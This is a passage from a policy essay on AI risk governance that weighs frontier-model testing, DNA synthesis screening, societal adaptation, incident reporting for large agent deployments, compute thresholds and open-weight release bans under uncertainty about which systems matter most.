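Some policies, such as testing frontier models and sharing the results with defenders, would be worthwhile whichever systems turn out to matter more. If discoveries need frontier models, the tests cover the systems that can make them. If weaker systems are enough, the tests show what those systems may be able to do a few months later.

Controls on the physical steps of an attack don't depend on which AI model the attacker uses. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a dangerous one whether the customer got help from a frontier model, a thousand ordinary agents or a textbook. Because a biological attack requires laboratory work, governments can intervene at that stage without restricting anyone's access to AI.

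Stronger general defences have the same advantage. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. They recommend it alongside restrictions, which become less practical as the number of developers grows. In cybersecurity, adaptation includes repairing known flaws quickly and keeping backups. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) also advocates AI models that learn normal patterns of activity and respond to deviations.

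Incident reports should also cover the whole range of systems. SB 315 encourages frontier developers to report serious incidents involving their less advanced models but doesn't require it. Requiring reports from companies that run very large numbers of agents would be even more useful, because the original developer may never learn what happened. To keep the burden small, the requirement could depend on how much computation a company uses and on its agents' access to sensitive systems.

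Other measures are harder to justify without knowing the answer. Raising a compute threshold frees smaller developers from paperwork, but it is a mistake if their models can do serious harm when run at scale. A long ban on open-weight releases makes sense only if those models add a serious danger that defenders can't reduce in time, and if other countries won't release equivalents. A short delay for one tested capability, with a review date, requires much less confidence about those two conditions.
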